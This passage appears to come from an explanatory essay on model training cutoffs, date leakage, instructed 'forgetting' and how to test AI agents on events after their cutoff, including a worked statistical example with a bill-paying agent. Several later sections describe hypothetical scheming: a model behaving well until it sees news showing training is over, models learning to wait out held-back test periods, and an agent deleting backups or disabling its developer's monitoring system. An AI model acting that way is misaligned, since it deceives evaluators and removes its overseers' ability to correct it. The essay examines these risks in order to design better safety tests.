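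Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way the library dates journals. A journal's date can be the year the series began, so later volumes of any journal founded before 1913 could pass the filter. That year is the earliest the text could have been written. To keep newer text out reliably, a filter needs the latest possible date, which a crawler's date provides.

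Talkie has leaks too. An earlier, smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues list wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books as possible sources, and they found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages tends to insert modern facts. Post-training can leak style as well as facts. They used a Claude model to judge talkie's answers during post-training, and afterwards the smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those in web articles.

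For recent cutoffs, the best test questions are about things nobody could have predicted, an approach developed in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*. Yan and Tang give an example from that work in a poster also titled *DatedGPT*. Researchers asked an ordinary model to identify the risks of 2020 from companies' 2019 earnings calls, and it named COVID-19 in 6.8% of its outputs. Nobody could have worked out that name from a 2019 call. A model that names Joe Biden as the winner of the 2020 election might have guessed, since he was already a candidate in 2019.

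A developer who tests an existing model also needs its measured cutoff. Amazon has not declared a cutoff for its Nova Pro model, and the model's answer when asked is October 2023. Pęzik and colleagues found that its knowledge of the news extends to May 2024. A developer who relied on the October date would have wrongly treated seven months of news as unseen by the model.

### Telling an ordinary model to forget

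Telling a finished model to ignore everything after a certain date would be much cheaper. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 300 unexpected events, such as disasters and election results. They told each model that the current date was a week, a month or a year before the event, then asked for the event's exact date. They counted only events whose dates the model knew.

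Even when explicitly told not to use later information, GPT-4o gave the real date for 38% of events a week away, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 27% and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 98%. For events a year away, the figures were 3.5%, 1.9% and 72%. The questions may exaggerate the problem, because asking for the exact date "when" something happened implies it has already happened.

The share-price task avoids that difficulty. Liu and colleagues asked for the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead. Without the instruction, GPT-4o came within 3% of the actual price 87% of the time. With it, the figure fell to 7%, but the average gap between its forecasts and professional analysts' rose from about $72 to $491. The instruction seems to have made the model avoid the price it had memorized rather than forecast as if it had never seen that price.

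Newer models do better but still leak. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the event questions with gaps of 1, 14 and 30 days. On average, GPT-5.4 gave the real date 22% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42%. The instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better when placed before the question than after it.

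Ding and colleagues then trained smaller models to spot the leaks. GPT-5.4 read candidate answers, explained which claims depended on later knowledge and judged each answer. The smaller models were trained to write these critiques but not to give the answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, leakage fell from 77% to 0.75% on the event questions, but only from 22% to 14% when the model had to list facts about a topic as of an earlier date. The method is better at stopping a model from giving one forbidden date than at keeping later knowledge out of a longer answer.

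Even with no leakage, this would be a poor substitute for an early cutoff in a safety test. The later facts are still in the weights, and the model has only learned to leave them out of its answers. A model might plan to behave well until it reads about an event that was not in its training data. If the developer shows it news from 2024 and tells it to forget that year, it can still recognize the news, so it would have no reason to think training is over and would keep behaving well during the test.

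### Time order and true dates

Hubinger and colleagues proposed two ways to make a model treat text from after its cutoff as a real continuation of its training text. The first is to train on text in time order, as Kelly and colleagues later did. Ordinary training shuffles the years, so a model may see an election result before the opinion polls. In time order, the model always has to predict text slightly newer than what it has already seen, so predicting next week's news after release is the same task it was trained on.

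*Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* offers modest evidence that the history of a subject helps predict later writing about it. Its best model tracked how the contexts in which words appeared changed from year to year, and used this to predict real research abstracts from 2021. Its perplexity was 19.8, compared with 21.1 for the best model fine-tuned only on earlier abstracts.

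Hubinger and colleagues point out that time-ordered data can be divided into many short steps into the future or a few long ones. Training text from 2013 to 2024 contains an enormous number of one-minute steps but only eleven one-year steps. They think a developer could probably chain short predictions to reach further ahead, but they are less sure that a model trained this way would predict a distant year directly.

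Their second proposal is to label every training document with its true date and web address, placing the labels at random points in the text so that a developer can start a label anywhere and see which date the model fills in. To test for date disbelief, the developer could give the model an unlabelled report from a withheld month and see whether it predicts that month or an earlier one.

False labels in training would teach the model that later dates are unreliable. Suppose the developer adds 10,000 invented reports marked 2031. No genuine report from that year exists yet, so every 2031 label in the training data is false, and the model could reasonably treat a genuine 2031 label as fake too. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to honest labels and make that commitment as obvious to the model as possible.

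A developer who still wants to train on invented reports could label them with the date they were actually written and mention 2031 only in the text. The labels would then be accurate, but they would also reveal to the model that the reports are made up. Withheld events avoid this problem because a report from March 2026 can be labeled with its real date.

### A test with twelve months of events

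In another version of the bill-paying example, the agent's training text ends in November 2025. The developer has real events from December 2025 to November 2026 and prepares 250 tasks for each month. Each task uses that month's news, prices and software, and the agent can search only pages that existed by then. The agent passes if it phones the supplier before paying money into a new account.

Suppose it passes all 3,000 tasks. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

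*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the average failure rate on such tasks in those twelve months is below about 0.1%.

The limit for any single month is much looser, at about 1.2% with 250 trials. An agent that failed on 1% of the November tasks and on nothing else would have an 8% chance of passing the whole test.

Independent trials are also hard to get. If the 3,000 tasks are 30 versions of each of 100 news stories, and the agent does the same thing in all 30 versions of a story, the developer effectively has 100 trials. The limit then rises from 0.1% to about 3%.

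The dates of the agent's failures can suggest whether it gets worse as time passes after its cutoff. If it fails twelve times, all in the last six months, the developer should suspect that it does, because a constant failure rate would produce that split with a chance of only 1 in 4,096. A further set of tasks from before the cutoff would show how often the agent skips the call when the news is familiar.

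The bank failure and the news reports in the test can be real, but the payment system has to be a copy because the developer can't let an untested agent send real money. An agent might detect the copy even if everything else is genuine.

The developer also has to decide which model to test. Releasing the one with the early cutoff means selling a model that is a year out of date. Training a second model on newer text avoids this, but the test result applies to the second model only if the two learned the same habits. A cheaper option is to test the model on events from the months between its cutoff and its release. For Claude Fable 5.1, those were July and August 2026. Two months provide far fewer events than twelve, but the developer can test the model that people will use. The test is valid only if no news from those months entered the model's post-training.

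### From those months to later years

The 0.1% limit does not carry over to 2031. The failure rate in 2031 could exceed the tested rate by as much as the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs, according to the earlier result. Five years of new office-holders, companies and software would make that distance close to 1, so that result gives no useful limit. To apply the test to 2031, the developer has to assume that the agent will respond to five years of unfamiliar events much as it responded to one year of them.

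This assumption is reasonable for some faults, such as the agent asking permission only when a payment system belongs to a company it knows from training. A company founded in 2026 is as unfamiliar to the agent as one founded in 2028, so the monthly test would probably reveal the fault. The test would be less likely to reveal a fault that appears only when most of the companies in a file are unfamiliar.

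A model that is waiting for training to end is harder to judge. The models described earlier came out between two months and about a year after their cutoffs. A model that reads about an event from twelve months after its cutoff therefore has good reason to think it has been released. If it planned to misbehave after release, it might well do so in the test, so events from the last of the twelve months are the most informative. But if developers routinely held back a year of events and wrote about it, later models could learn this from their training text and wait two years.

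Researchers could test part of the assumption with existing models. DatedGPT's 2013 model has seen no events from after its cutoff, more than a decade ago, so they could train it to have a simple habit and check whether its behaviour on events from the first year after the cutoff predicts its behaviour on events from the tenth. No such experiment seems to have been published. Developers could learn about trained habits this way, but not about plans, because a model of that size is too weak to make them.

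### Retesting and updating after release

Each month after release brings events that the model has not seen. The developer can test the model on them, correct any failures and then add the month's text to its training. Kelly and colleagues' yearly copies are a working example of such step-by-step updating, although the researchers made all the copies in retrospect.

Each update moves the last training date closer to the present, but never past it. If an update takes *a* weeks to prepare and one comes out every *b* weeks, the model in use is *a* to *a* + *b* weeks behind. For example, two weeks of preparation and an update every four weeks would leave it two to six weeks behind. A model that learned continuously from its users might be only hours behind, but its developer would have only hours to test each version. Every update also changes the weights, so a clean result for the old version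 may not hold for the new one.

This is enough when somebody can notice and correct the first mistake. If the agent skips the phone call after a real bank failure in 2031, a company may lose one payment, and the developer can retrain the agent before the next bank fails. But all copies of the agent have the same weights and receive the same news on the same day. If 10,000 companies use it and 5% of them have a supplier at the failed bank, it could send 500 payments to the wrong account before anyone reports the first. The developer could limit the damage by letting a small share of the copies read new material a few days before the others. That would work for a search tool the developer controls, but not for the emails companies receive.

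Updating a model does not help when its first mistake prevents any correction. An agent that runs a company's computers could delete the backups, or switch off the system its developer uses to monitor and update it. A developer also can't update an open-weight model that somebody downloaded years earlier. In these cases the model has to behave well the first time it sees the new evidence, and a test on last month's events can't include that evidence.
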